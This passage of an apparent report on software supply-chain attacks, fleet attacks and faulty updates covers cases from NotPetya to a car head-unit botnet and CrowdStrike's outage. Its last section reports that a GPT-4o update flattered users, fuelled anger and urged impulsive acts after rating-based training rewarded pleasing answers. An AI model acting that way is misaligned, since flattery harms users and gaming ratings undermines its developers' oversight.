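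The same link failed in 2026 at Disc Soft, which makes DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images. Kaspersky (2026) found that installers on the official website had contained a backdoor since 8 April and carried the developer's valid signature. Kaspersky saw several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries. On most of these computers the attackers tried only to collect a description of the machine and its software. About a dozen, belonging to government, scientific, manufacturing and retail organisations, received a second backdoor. Some of the commands that delivered it contained typing errors, so Kaspersky concluded that a person had probably entered them.

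The Daemon Tools attack ran for about a month before Kaspersky noticed it in early May. The developer, Disc Soft, could start on a fix only after an outsider told it about the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Daemon Tools Developer Confirms Software Was Trojanized* reports that Disc Soft then released a clean version in less than 12 hours and traced the fault to its build environment.

### The vendor's update server

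M.E.Doc is accounting software that many Ukrainian companies use. In 2017, attackers logged in to its update server with stolen administrator credentials and redirected the server's traffic through their own machine, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. They restored the original settings a few hours later. SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials* reports that they had also placed a backdoor in the program's updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June.

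On 27 June they used this access to release NotPetya. It encrypted a computer's data and demanded $300 for its recovery, but ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) concludes that the attackers wanted to cause damage and had made recovery very unlikely. NotPetya spread from the computers of M.E.Doc's users to others on the same networks, and Cisco Talos soon saw infections at organisations with no obvious connection to Ukraine. The Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone.

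The Hill's *NotPetya installed on Ukrainian computers came with an email harvesting backdoor* reports that the backdoor also collected email logins. For 74 days after the first bad update, M.E.Doc's customers were therefore exposed to what looked like ordinary espionage, and the attackers already had the access they needed when they turned to destruction.

ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, installs a program called Live Update on most of its machines. It updates both applications and the firmware that starts the computer, so it is the closest of these cases to a vehicle's update channel. Between June and November 2018, attackers used it to distribute a backdoored version of the program, in an operation Kaspersky named ShadowHammer. SecurityWeek's *Hijacked Software Update Utility Could Have Impacted Over 1 Million ASUS Users* reports that the attackers signed this version with a stolen ASUS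 certificate.

The backdoor looked for about 600 specific computers, which it identified by their MAC addresses. *"Operation Shadowhammer" hacker group invades ASUS computers* (2019), from the news site Axios, points out that the attackers must have known beforehand which machines they wanted. It is uncertain how many other machines installed the update. eWeek's *Asus Confirms Attack Against Update Tool That Exposed Users to Risk* reports that Symantec found at least 13,000, four fifths of which belonged to consumers. Kaspersky counted more than 57,000 among its own customers and thought the total might exceed a million. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives the researchers' estimate as roughly 500,000. The Symantec and Kaspersky counts include only computers that each company could see, so they are minimums, while the two larger figures are extrapolations.

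Kaspersky discovered the operation in January 2019, two months after it ended. MCPmag's *Asus Supply Chain Attack* (2019) reports that ASUS then released a more secure version of its update software and a tool for checking computers, and said that the attackers had targeted only a very small number of users. It is not publicly known what the attackers did on those users' machines.

Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on the servers of the vendor of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program for Windows. The altered files made the program download malicious software, and the attackers restored the originals each time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) found that each alteration lasted only five to ten minutes, so anyone who inspected the servers at another time would have found nothing wrong. The group's investigators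 had never seen such brief alterations in an attack of this kind.

The attackers used the route by which AOMEI delivered promotional pop-ups, not the program's main updates. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026), written by employees of the software company ManageEngine, reports that the program did not check who had written the file that told it what to download. The file also contained the checksum for the download, so the checksum gave no more protection than the one in Tesla's gateway in 2016. A manufacturer that has carefully protected its main update path may have a less important one, such as for advertising or maps, that nobody examined as closely.

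On 28 May, ManageEngine's monitoring software recorded the attack at two unconnected customers in different countries. When one of them reported it on 7 June, the malicious file had already deleted itself, and only the monitoring record remained. Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* that ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June, and that AOMEI first suggested someone had altered the update on its way to the customers. The attackers struck at least twice more. In July ManageEngine gave AOMEI the exact time of one attack, and only then did AOMEI find traces of the intrusion. By 20 October it still had not identified or notified the affected customers. Google had notified the victims it knew of, in almost a dozen countries, but expected there were more.

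cPGuard is a security program for web servers, made by OPSShield. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that an attacker placed fake updates in the company's storage within five minutes in the early hours of 2 November 2026. Over little more than 70 minutes, about 2,950 customers' servers installed one and ran it with full administrator rights. The fake update copied scrambled passwords, login keys and the keys to cloud storage. The attacker needed about ten hours from first probing the company's systems to publishing the update. OPSShield has released a clean version, but does not yet know how the attacker obtained the key that allowed the upload.

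OPSShield attributes the speed to the attackers' use of AI tools, which it says now do in hours what used to take weeks. This is plausible in 2026, but the speed is the only evidence it gives that these attackers used AI, and a skilled person who had attacked similar companies before might also have been fast.

Vendors sometimes notice an attack themselves. On 20 January 2026, an update server for eScan, an antivirus program from the Indian company MicroWorld, distributed a malicious file for about two hours. According to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise*, MicroWorld said that its own monitoring detected the incident, and that it isolated the affected systems within an hour and switched off its worldwide update service for more than eight hours. But Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) says MicroWorld contained the attack the next day, after the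 security company Morphisec had informed it. MicroWorld disputes Morphisec's report and told SecurityWeek that it was consulting lawyers.

The malicious eScan update also changed the program's settings to block further updates, so MicroWorld could not send a fix through the usual updates. A car that could no longer receive updates would have to go to a workshop.

### The company that hosts the download

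The small team behind Notepad++, a free text editor, rented space on a server shared with the hosting company's other customers. From June 2025, attackers who had broken into that server intercepted requests for updates. They sent some users to their own server, which offered malicious software, while everyone else received the genuine update. Security Affairs' *Nation-state hack exploited hosting infrastructure to hijack Notepad++ updates* reports that the attackers lost access to the shared server on 2 September but kept redirecting updates with credentials stolen from the hosting company. The attack lasted until December.

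TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers* confirms that redirecting requests worked only because Notepad++ had a weak check on its updates. The project has since moved to another host and strengthened the check.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, made the problem public in early December. According to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*, he knew of three organisations, all with interests in East Asia, that intruders had breached through Notepad++. The maintainer, Don Ho, confirmed the attack two months later. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, cites an attribution of the attack to a Chinese group called Lotus Blossom. Nobody has published how many users the attackers redirected.

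### Reach, targets and discovery

Brackets in the table mark the link that failed. The "Unnoticed" period runs from the first bad update to the first detection, public or private, or to the end of the attack if the vendor stopped it within hours.

| Attack | Received the bad update | Targeted afterwards | Unnoticed | Who found it | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 (maintainer) | No count; mostly pre-release Linux systems | None known | 34 days | An engineer puzzled by slow logins | None known |
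| SolarWinds, 2020 (build system) | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and 9 US agencies | Almost nine months | FireEye, itself a victim | Espionage |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 (build system) | Several thousand computers in Kaspersky's data | About a dozen | About a month | Kaspersky | System details copied; a few machines open to remote control |
| M.E.Doc, 2017 (update server) | No count | No selection in the final attack | 74 days | Investigators, after NotPetya had struck | Over 2,000 companies hit in Ukraine, more abroad |
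| ASUS, 2018 (update server, signing) | 13,000 to over a million | About 600 | Up to seven months | Kaspersky | Not publicly known |
| AOMEI, 2026 (update server) | No count; almost a dozen countries | Whoever checked for updates in the right minutes | Four weeks or more | ManageEngine | Remote access; passwords in scrambled form |
| cPGuard, 2026 (update server) | About 2,950 servers | All of them | Just over 70 minutes | OPSShield disclosed it | Passwords and keys copied |
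| eScan, 2026 (update server) | No count | No selection reported | About two hours | Disputed: MicroWorld or Morphisec | Antivirus disabled |
| Notepad++, 2025 (hosting) | Selected users only | At least three organisations | About six months | Beaumont, from victims' reports | Break-ins at those organisations |

In the SolarWinds, ASUS and DAEMON Tools attacks, the attackers had no interest in most of the people who received the update. They targeted about 0.6% of SolarWinds' 18,000 recipients and roughly 0.1% of the estimated 500,000 for ASUS. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists this as a general pattern. Spies have good reason to limit their targets, since each additional machine on which they become active increases the chance of detection. The attackers on Notepad++ and AOMEI went further and limited who received the bad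 update, by selecting which users got it or the minute in which it was delivered.

The attackers chose this restraint. Nothing in the update channel prevented them from acting on every connected machine that had taken the update, as the M.E.Doc and cPGuard attackers did. For a fleet, the second column of the table therefore matters more than the third.

Outsiders found most of these attacks, partly by luck. Freund was not looking for a backdoor, and FireEye was itself a victim of the attack it discovered. ManageEngine happened to have monitoring software on two computers that asked for updates during the right few minutes. The vendors had the server logs and the source code but were seldom the first to find an attack, and AOMEI could not find the intrusion even after a warning. These cases are a biased sample. The public may never hear of an intruder whom a vendor catches before a bad update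 goes out, which makes vendors look worse than they are. Attacks that nobody has found are also missing, which makes the times to discovery look too short.

A valid signature gave no protection at SolarWinds, Disc Soft or ASUS, because the attackers had changed the program before the vendor signed it or could sign it themselves. The XZ Utils attack was similar, since each Linux distributor would have built and approved its own copy from a file that was already compromised. Independently rebuilding the programs from source and comparing them with the released copies might have exposed some of these attacks. A proper signature check would have helped at AOMEI and Notepad++, where the attackers controlled only the steps after signing. At cPGuard, the upload key alone was apparently enough to make the servers run the file.

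The Hacker News' *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026) describes how Eye Security, a security company that had no part in developing Time4Popcorn, switched off the program's updater. The updater could install code with elevated privileges without verifying it, and Eye Security used this flaw to send out more than two million updates that disabled it. The number of computers affected may be smaller than the number of updates. A criminal in the same position could have used the updater to install anything.

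### From office computers to vehicles

Carmakers and their suppliers, like the makers of a text editor, write code on ordinary computers, build it on servers, and store it with hosting companies. An intruder could enter at any of those points by the methods used against SolarWinds or M.E.Doc. The effect of a malicious update on a vehicle is less certain, because the attacks in this section hit office computers and servers, and none of the attackers was trying to move a machine.

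Most of these attackers wanted information, or passwords that lead to more information. Such an attacker needs the infected computer to keep working normally, which explains both the long times to discovery and the small number of active victims. An attacker who wanted to stop or crash vehicles would want them to stop working normally, and everyone would notice within minutes of the harmful behaviour starting. Early detection would depend on finding the change while it was dormant, as NotPetya's backdoor was for 74 days. The table's espionage figures are a fair guide to how long a dormant change might go undetected, but they give little idea of how much harm would follow.

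The attackers' motives are the weakest reason for comfort, because a manufacturer that finds an intruder copying data from its update server cannot conclude that the intruder wants only data. Eight of these nine attacks caused no deliberate large-scale destruction, and an attacker who can read a government's email has little to gain from disabling its computers. But the M.E.Doc attackers collected logins through the same backdoor that later delivered NotPetya.

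The knowledge an attacker needs is a bigger obstacle. NotPetya's creators had to understand Windows, which runs on many millions of similar computers, whereas the software in a braking unit differs between manufacturers and often between models. Valasek and Miller needed years for one Jeep. But preventing a vehicle from starting probably requires much less understanding than steering it, and NotPetya also did its damage by making machines unusable. An intruder inside a manufacturer could read the source code and documents that the Jeep researchers did not have.

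Discovery may be harder for vehicles too. Kaspersky, Symantec and ManageEngine noticed attacks because their software was running on customers' computers and was independent of the vendor that had sent the bad update. Owners cannot normally install a security program of their choice on a car's braking unit or a robot's motor controller, and the machine sends its data to the manufacturer. If an intruder controls the manufacturer's systems, few other people can see that something has changed. Freund's discovery depended on a curious user having access to the software and the tools to take it apart, and fewer users of a closed machine have both.

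## Attacks and insider interference on fleets in use

In June 2026, Kaspersky researchers found an Android app on car head units that had no user interface and did not pose as a useful program. The units' own update program had installed it. According to Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car*, this is the first documented malware to reach head units by a route specific to that kind of device. Of the public cases, it is the closest to a compromised vehicle update, because criminals used a vendor's update channel to put software of their choice into cars that people were driving.

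### Malware from the head unit's own updater

The infected units run software from DoFun, a Chinese company. *Android car head units infected with proxy botnet malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes DoFun as a supplier for aftermarket head units, which owners fit after buying the car. DoFun claims on its website to have more than 30 million vehicle owners as users, according to Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road*.

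DoFun's updater, TWCore, is a legitimate system app that downloads the files a server specifies. The server can also make it install apps that the unit never had. The attackers used this feature to install JarService, a small program that only unpacks and starts a second program. The second program downloads more code from the attackers' server, and that code checks back every 90 minutes for instructions. The driver does not have to click on anything.

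The attackers were after money. The malware can open hidden advertisements, so that advertisers pay for fake views. It also turns the head unit into a proxy, which lets strangers send internet traffic that seems to come from the car. Kaspersky links the operation to two companies that sell access to such proxies. The driver would probably notice a slower screen and a slower connection.

Kaspersky attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to MoYu Group, based on names left in the code and servers the group had used before. Kaspersky also connects the group to BADBOX, a large network of hijacked Android devices. Researchers at Nokia found the same relay module in television boxes at about the same time and independently identified much of the same server network, which strengthens the attribution.

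For *How BADBOX-Linked Malware Turned Automotive Head Units into Proxy Nodes*, the car security company VicOne took apart a copy of TWCore and found that it checked downloads only with a checksum, the same weakness as in Tesla's gateway in 2016. TWCore also accepted unsigned, fleet-wide commands over an unencrypted connection, and every unit had the same built-in login details. On units outside China, it switched off Android's own check on new apps.

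Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers came to use the channel. The shared login details suggest that they may not have needed to break into DoFun. But Kaspersky's list of download addresses shows that the malware was stored under the same domain as the update service, so the attackers could apparently also place files there. They could have done so with a stolen password, through an insider, or through a business partner who abused an arrangement with DoFun. The published evidence is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

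The number of infected cars is also unknown. The figure of 30 million is DoFun's own claim about its customers and is at most an upper limit. Kaspersky (2026) announced in August that DoFun had reported fixing the problem, but neither company has said whether the fix removed the malware from units already infected.

Neither Kaspersky nor VicOne reports any effect on driving. Head units have partial control over some vehicle functions, and the researchers reached the Jeep's brakes through its head unit. Whether the same is possible through a DoFun unit depends on the car and on how the installer connected the unit. The attackers could download and run any code on the head unit, so they could have tried. They had little reason to, since a car that misbehaves goes to a workshop and stops earning them money.

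Kaspersky's "first" refers to the route of infection, because malware had reached head units before. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN Security reported on BADBOX 2.0, a network of more than a million cheap Android devices that included aftermarket car units. The FBI warned about such units the same year, according to The Record's *Hackers infecting Android car systems to build proxy botnet*.

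### A backdoor inside signed tablet updates

A signature check would have made the DoFun attack harder, but signature checks did not protect users of several brands of Android tablet from Keenadu, a backdoor in the tablets' firmware. Kaspersky's *Divide and conquer* describes how Keenadu loads itself into every app the user opens, can give any app any permission, and can report the tablet's location. Keenadu's operators have mostly used it for advertising fraud.

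The manufacturer Alldocube publishes its firmware files, so Kaspersky could examine old versions without buying a tablet. For one model, the first firmware, from 7 November 2023, was clean, but every later version up to 20 May 2024 contained the backdoor. Owners who bought a clean tablet therefore infected it by installing the updates. For a related model, Kaspersky found the backdoor in firmware from August 2023 and in all later versions, including those released after Alldocube publicly acknowledged malware in one of its tablets.

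All of these files carried valid signatures. Kaspersky concludes that breaking into the update server would not have been enough, and that someone probably added the backdoor while the firmware was being built, as at SolarWinds. The malicious component had a name in the source code that suggested it came from the chip maker MediaTek, which makes no such component. Kaspersky (2026) thinks the manufacturers probably did not know about the backdoor.

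Owners could not delete Keenadu, because removing the infected file stops the tablet from starting. They needed clean firmware from the manufacturer, delivered through the same update channel that had infected the tablets. Alldocube has since issued new firmware versions, which Kaspersky found clean.

The attackers behind Keenadu secured their updates more carefully than DoFun did. Their backdoor verifies a digital signature on each module it downloads, so that nobody else can take over the infected tablets.

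The tablet case is relevant to cars because tablet makers and head unit makers both build on Android and add components from outside suppliers, so the same harmful component could end up in either product. Such a component would be harder to hide in safety-critical units if the carmaker writes and reviews their code itself. There is no publicly known case of one in a braking or steering unit.

### Attacks that stopped machines

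The attack on Viasat, an American satellite internet company, is the best documented case of an intruder disabling a large part of a fleet at once. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of Viasat's modems across Europe went offline. According to the company's account, published the following month, the intruder got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages the modems. From there the intruder sent legitimate management commands to many modems at the same time, overwriting data they needed to connect.

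Viasat reported no evidence that anyone had altered its firmware files or its normal update process. The security company SentinelOne later found a program built to erase modems and routers, and Viasat confirmed that a management command had run this program on its modems. By the definitions used for cars, this was a remote command, but it had the effect of a malicious update. If a fleet's operator can run any program by command, those commands are a second update channel that the signature checks on normal updates do not cover.

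Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems because many owners could not easily repair theirs from home. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack. The damage went well beyond the war zone. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity because they did not need the link to run.

Attackers can also do harm by shutting down the update channel. In July 2025 a group of Russian volunteers reported an attack on the servers that distribute their "1001" firmware, which removes the flight limits that the Chinese manufacturer DJI builds into its drones. Russian forces use drones modified this way in Ukraine. Service centres install the firmware from laptops supplied by the volunteers, and owners cannot download it themselves.

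According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the attackers displayed a false message on the laptops and then switched off the servers. The volunteers first said it was extremely unlikely that anyone had altered the firmware. They later checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. This is reasonable evidence, but the check covered only one week, and the volunteers were checking their own work and had good reason to reassure the soldiers who depend on them.

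They nevertheless told hundreds of service centres to stop using the laptops, because the attackers might still have had access. Shakirov calculates from the group's own figures that the centres had been modifying 500 to 560 drones a day, so each day of the pause would have delayed about that many. The group's figures are hard to verify, and at least one specialist doubts them. The volunteers had restricted distribution to keep the firmware out of Ukrainian hands, but this also meant that losing their servers halted the work everywhere. Nobody has claimed responsibility for the attack. Shakirov considers Ukrainian military intelligence a reasonable guess, because it had claimed a similar attack on another drone firmware project in 2024.

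An attack on a company's servers can immobilise cars even if the attacker sends nothing to the cars themselves. In January 2026 the Russian car alarm company Delta, which has tens of thousands of customers, reported an attack on its systems. According to Russian news reports cited by The Record, owners could not unlock their cars or switch off the alarms, and some said their engines had stopped while they were driving. *Control Plane Under Attack* (Levi, 2026), an analysis by an employee of a vehicle security company, treats the incident as a platform outage that locked people out of their cars.

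Engines stopping would be the most serious effect on driving in any of these cases, but the reports of it come from customers, through the press. Delta maintained that most of its services were working normally. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers chose to stop particular engines or changed any software in the cars. The alarms may have reacted badly to losing contact with the server, in which case their design was already dangerous before the attack. Enercon's turbines kept running when they lost contact.

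An outsider often can't tell such an attack from a fault. In late 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia would not start or lost their engines after the satellite link to their alarm modules failed. The Moscow Times (2025) quotes a representative of the dealer group Rolf as saying that the failure might have been deliberate, but no evidence had emerged. Some owners got their cars going again by disabling or restarting the module.

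### People who already had access

An attack on cars in Texas required no technical skill. In 2010 *Wired* reported that more than 100 customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, had found that their cars would not start or that their horns honked continuously. The dealership sold cars on credit and fitted them with a device that let it disable the ignition if a customer fell behind on payments. Police traced the commands to the home internet connection of a recently laid-off employee.

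The dealership had closed the man's account when he left, but according to the police he used a colleague's login. He could see a list of about 1,100 customers and worked through it. Staff mistook the first complaints for mechanical faults, and the attacks continued for several days until the dealership changed all its passwords. The device could not stop a car that was already running, but owners missed work, and some disconnected their batteries to silence the horn.

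The attack therefore went unrecognized, even though every victim noticed its effects. Requiring more than a password to log in and capping how many cars one account could disable in a day are ordinary measures that would probably have limited it. The device's manufacturer had already limited the harm by making the device unable to act on a moving car.

The Polish manufacturer Newag has been accused of interfering with trains it made. In 2022 several of its Impuls trains would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, to find out why. In December 2023 they reported that most of the roughly 30 trains they examined, which belonged to several operators, had software containing conditions for locking the train.

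According to the researchers, one condition for the lock was that the train had stood for some time at a competitor's workshop, which the software recognised from satellite coordinates. Another was a date. To a driver or mechanic, the locked train seemed to have broken down. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab that released the lock.

Newag denies having put any such locks in its trains. It has suggested that someone else altered the software, and has questioned whether the trains are safe after outsiders worked on them. The researchers say they read the software but did not change it. They found similar code on trains of several operators, which makes it less likely that one workshop planted it but does not show who wrote or approved the code, or at which company. An independent comparison of the trains' software with Newag's archived versions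 could settle much of the dispute.

Newag sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. Hearings began in August 2024, and Polish prosecutors opened a separate investigation. By the end of 2024 no court had decided who was responsible for the code.

If the researchers are right, the company entitled to write the software wrote it, so there was no break-in and a signature check would have accepted the code. Operators could have protected themselves only if they had the right to inspect the code or have someone else inspect it, and Newag's lawsuit gives other researchers a reason to refuse such work.

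### No known malicious update that changed how a vehicle drives

The cases differ in what the attackers changed and in how much the public knows about them.

| Case | How the machines were affected | Number | Main effect | Unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoFun, 2026 | Malware through the vendor's updater | No count | Advertising fraud, relayed traffic | How the attackers got into the channel |
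| Keenadu, 2026 | Backdoor in signed firmware | 13,715 users in Kaspersky's data | Advertising fraud | Who added it |
| Viasat, 2022 | Management commands | Tens of thousands of modems | No connection | Little |
| Drone firmware, 2025 | Servers switched off | Hundreds of service centres | Drone modification paused | Who attacked |
| Delta, 2026 | Attack on the company's servers | Not known; tens of thousands of customers | Cars locked or unable to start | Whether engines stopped on the road |
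| Texas, 2010 | Remote commands with a colleague's login | More than 100 cars | Cars unable to start | Little |
| Newag, reported 2023 | Code in the maker's software, according to researchers | Most of about 30 trains examined | Trains unable to start | Who wrote the code |

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a malicious update that changed how a vehicle in use steers, brakes or accelerates. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026), an overview from July, cites no attack in which anyone took over the driving, and describes mass immobilisation and data theft as more realistic. Kaspersky, which sells car security and so has no reason to play down the danger, wrote in August that the earlier car incidents it had covered were mostly data leaks or researchers' experiments.

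Newag's trains may be an exception, depending on what counts. Software that prevents a train from moving changes how it drives, and if the researchers are right, the manufacturer put it there on purpose. But no outsider compromised an update, and the trains failed to start rather than malfunctioning while moving.

In both cases where attackers installed software through the update channel, they needed the machines to keep working, as did the spies who attacked office computers. The attackers who wanted to stop machines sent commands or attacked servers. Sending a command is easier because it doesn't require a new program that runs correctly on the target, and Viasat's modems and the Texas cars accepted commands from anyone who had got into the right system. But seven cases are too few to support a general rule. The Viasat attackers needed a program that could erase modems, and DoFun's updater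 would have installed a destructive program as easily as a profitable one.

### The cases nobody hears about

A case report can prove that something is possible outside a laboratory, and it often shows which check was missing. The DoFun case, for instance, shows that criminals do target car updates. But these cases, like the attacks on office computers, are a biased sample, so they do not show how often attacks happen.

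Some attackers take steps to avoid detection. Keenadu's server sends a newly infected tablet nothing for the first two and a half months, so a reviewer who tests a new tablet for a few weeks would see little. After another security company described one of Keenadu's modules, the server began deleting that module from infected tablets. DoFun's updater may have delivered malware for about nineteen months before Kaspersky found it in June 2026. The download addresses contain dates as early as 7 November 2024, which may be when the attackers stored the files.

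Investigators' findings also depend on where they look. Kaspersky counted 13,715 users who had encountered Keenadu, with the most in Russia, Japan and Germany. Sophos, another security company, saw just over 500 infected devices in 40 countries by 4 March 2026, none of them made by Alldocube, the brand Kaspersky had studied most closely. Both counts, like those for ASUS, cover only the companies' own customers. Kaspersky also traced the DoFun malware through its customers' devices. It could not have traced a change in a braking unit that way.

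Victims decide how much about an attack becomes public. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* notes that Russian developers of military technology rarely admit to intrusions. The volunteers may have had little choice but to admit this one, because they had to warn hundreds of service centres and all the operators could see the message on the laptops.

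As with the Jeep, the lack of reports is good evidence that no malicious update has made large numbers of cars crash or stop, but much weaker evidence that no control unit contains an inactive backdoor. The Newag trains ran with their alleged locks in place until a rival workshop had a commercial reason to pay someone to read the code.

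## Faulty updates and traffic simulations as evidence of possible harm

Companies have damaged their own fleets by mistake several times. They then had to explain themselves to customers or regulators, so these accidents are often better documented in public than attacks are.

### A settings file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, an American security company, runs a program called Falcon on its customers' computers. New versions of Falcon go to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. In 2024 the company released small files describing new attack techniques separately and without these stages, to keep up with attackers.

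CrowdStrike released a faulty file by this second route at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines but including many that ran critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the fault grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut customers off from health care and banking.

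CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of values. Falcon compares activity on the computer with patterns in each file. For one type of activity, the files could contain patterns for 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because every earlier file, including those used in testing, had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The July file had a specific pattern there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value and ran past the end of its list. Because Falcon works in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

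CrowdStrike's automatic checker also assumed 21 values and approved the file. The company relied on that checker and on its earlier successes. Loading the file on a single Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault.

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. According to GeekWire, someone had to start each of the others in Windows' restricted safe mode and delete the file. Although the error lasted 78 minutes, repairs took up to ten days. By 29 July about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, which is within the normal weekly variation.

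CrowdStrike stresses that the file was configuration data and not code, but it crashed the computers all the same. A vehicle manufacturer that releases firmware in stages but sends new settings to every car at once could likewise let a faulty or malicious file reach the whole fleet quickly. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its configuration files in stages and letting customers decide when to accept them.

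### Two car updates that went wrong on the road

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance package it was testing with selected customers. The next morning, owners began to report false collision warnings and cars braking for no reason. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* quotes owners' descriptions, including "terrifying" and "almost undrivable". The main danger was that a car behind would hit the Tesla.

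According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021, amended in December), within hours of the first complaints the company cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On cars that had installed it, Tesla switched off the warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault. They tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning.

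The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries. When Tesla first filed the recall on 29 October, all but 17 of the cars it had counted by then already had the fix, and the last cars had it by 12 November. The company planned to mail recall letters on 28 December, when owners would no longer need to do anything.

The fault arose when a car woke from Sentry Mode, which monitors a parked car's surroundings, or from the standby mode for Summon. In both modes one of two chips sleeps to save power, and after waking the chips did not communicate properly. The neural networks that interpret the camera images then ran irregularly, and the car misjudged the speed of vehicles around it. Tesla does not explain why its testing missed the fault. A test driver whose car had not been in either mode would not have seen it.

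The fault affected relatively few cars because Tesla had released the version only to its beta testers. Tesla's emergency response also shows that the company can remotely switch off a safety system in customers' cars.

Four years later, on 10 October 2025, Jeep released an update for the telematics unit of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. The update disrupted communication between that unit and the processor that manages the hybrid drive. The processor could then reset while the vehicle was moving, which cut power to the wheels. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* (2025) quotes one owner who lost power on an interstate at 70 mph and again after restarting.

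Jeep cancelled the update that evening, but its customer-care staff told owners on a forum that the company could not remove copies the vehicles had already downloaded. According to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Bell, 2025), Jeep began sending out an automatic update on Saturday evening that restored the previous version. To receive it, a vehicle had to be switched on in an area with good mobile coverage, and Jeep recommended leaving it on for at least ten minutes. The Drive (2025) reported that owners could not tell which version they had, because the version number on the screen belonged to different software.

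Owners discovered the fault, and some dealers did not know about the update when vehicles arrived on tow trucks. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) states that the company opened its formal safety investigation on 14 October. The regulator, NHTSA, telephoned the same day to say it had received more than 200 complaints. Jeep's engineers had already been sending out their correction for three days, so the people who decide on recalls seem to have been well behind the engineers.

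The recall covered 24,238 vehicles in the United States and, according to The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update*, an estimated 1,707 in Canada. FCA US knew of no accidents. On 23 October, FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) told dealers to stop selling the affected vehicles and said a final remedy was still in development.

FCA US left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so what its testing missed is not publicly known. Jalopnik doubts that the testing was thorough, which is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that a faulty update was released.

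The Jeep case is directly relevant to attacks because faulty software in a telematics unit, which has no part in steering or braking, was enough to stop a vehicle on a motorway. Kaspersky's researchers could install modified firmware on one manufacturer's telematics units. If that manufacturer's cars depend on the unit in the same way, the researchers might have been able to stop them without touching any other control unit.

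### A model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

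The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that it writes more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

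Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had liked it. OpenAI had no test for flattery. The user trial was a poor substitute because it partly measured thumbs-up ratings, and a model that had learned to please people to earn good ratings was likely to do well on it.

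VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints, including that the model supported outright delusions. OpenAI was also monitoring its own data and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything because the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

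| Update | Reach | What testing missed | How the fault came to light | Release to withdrawal | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
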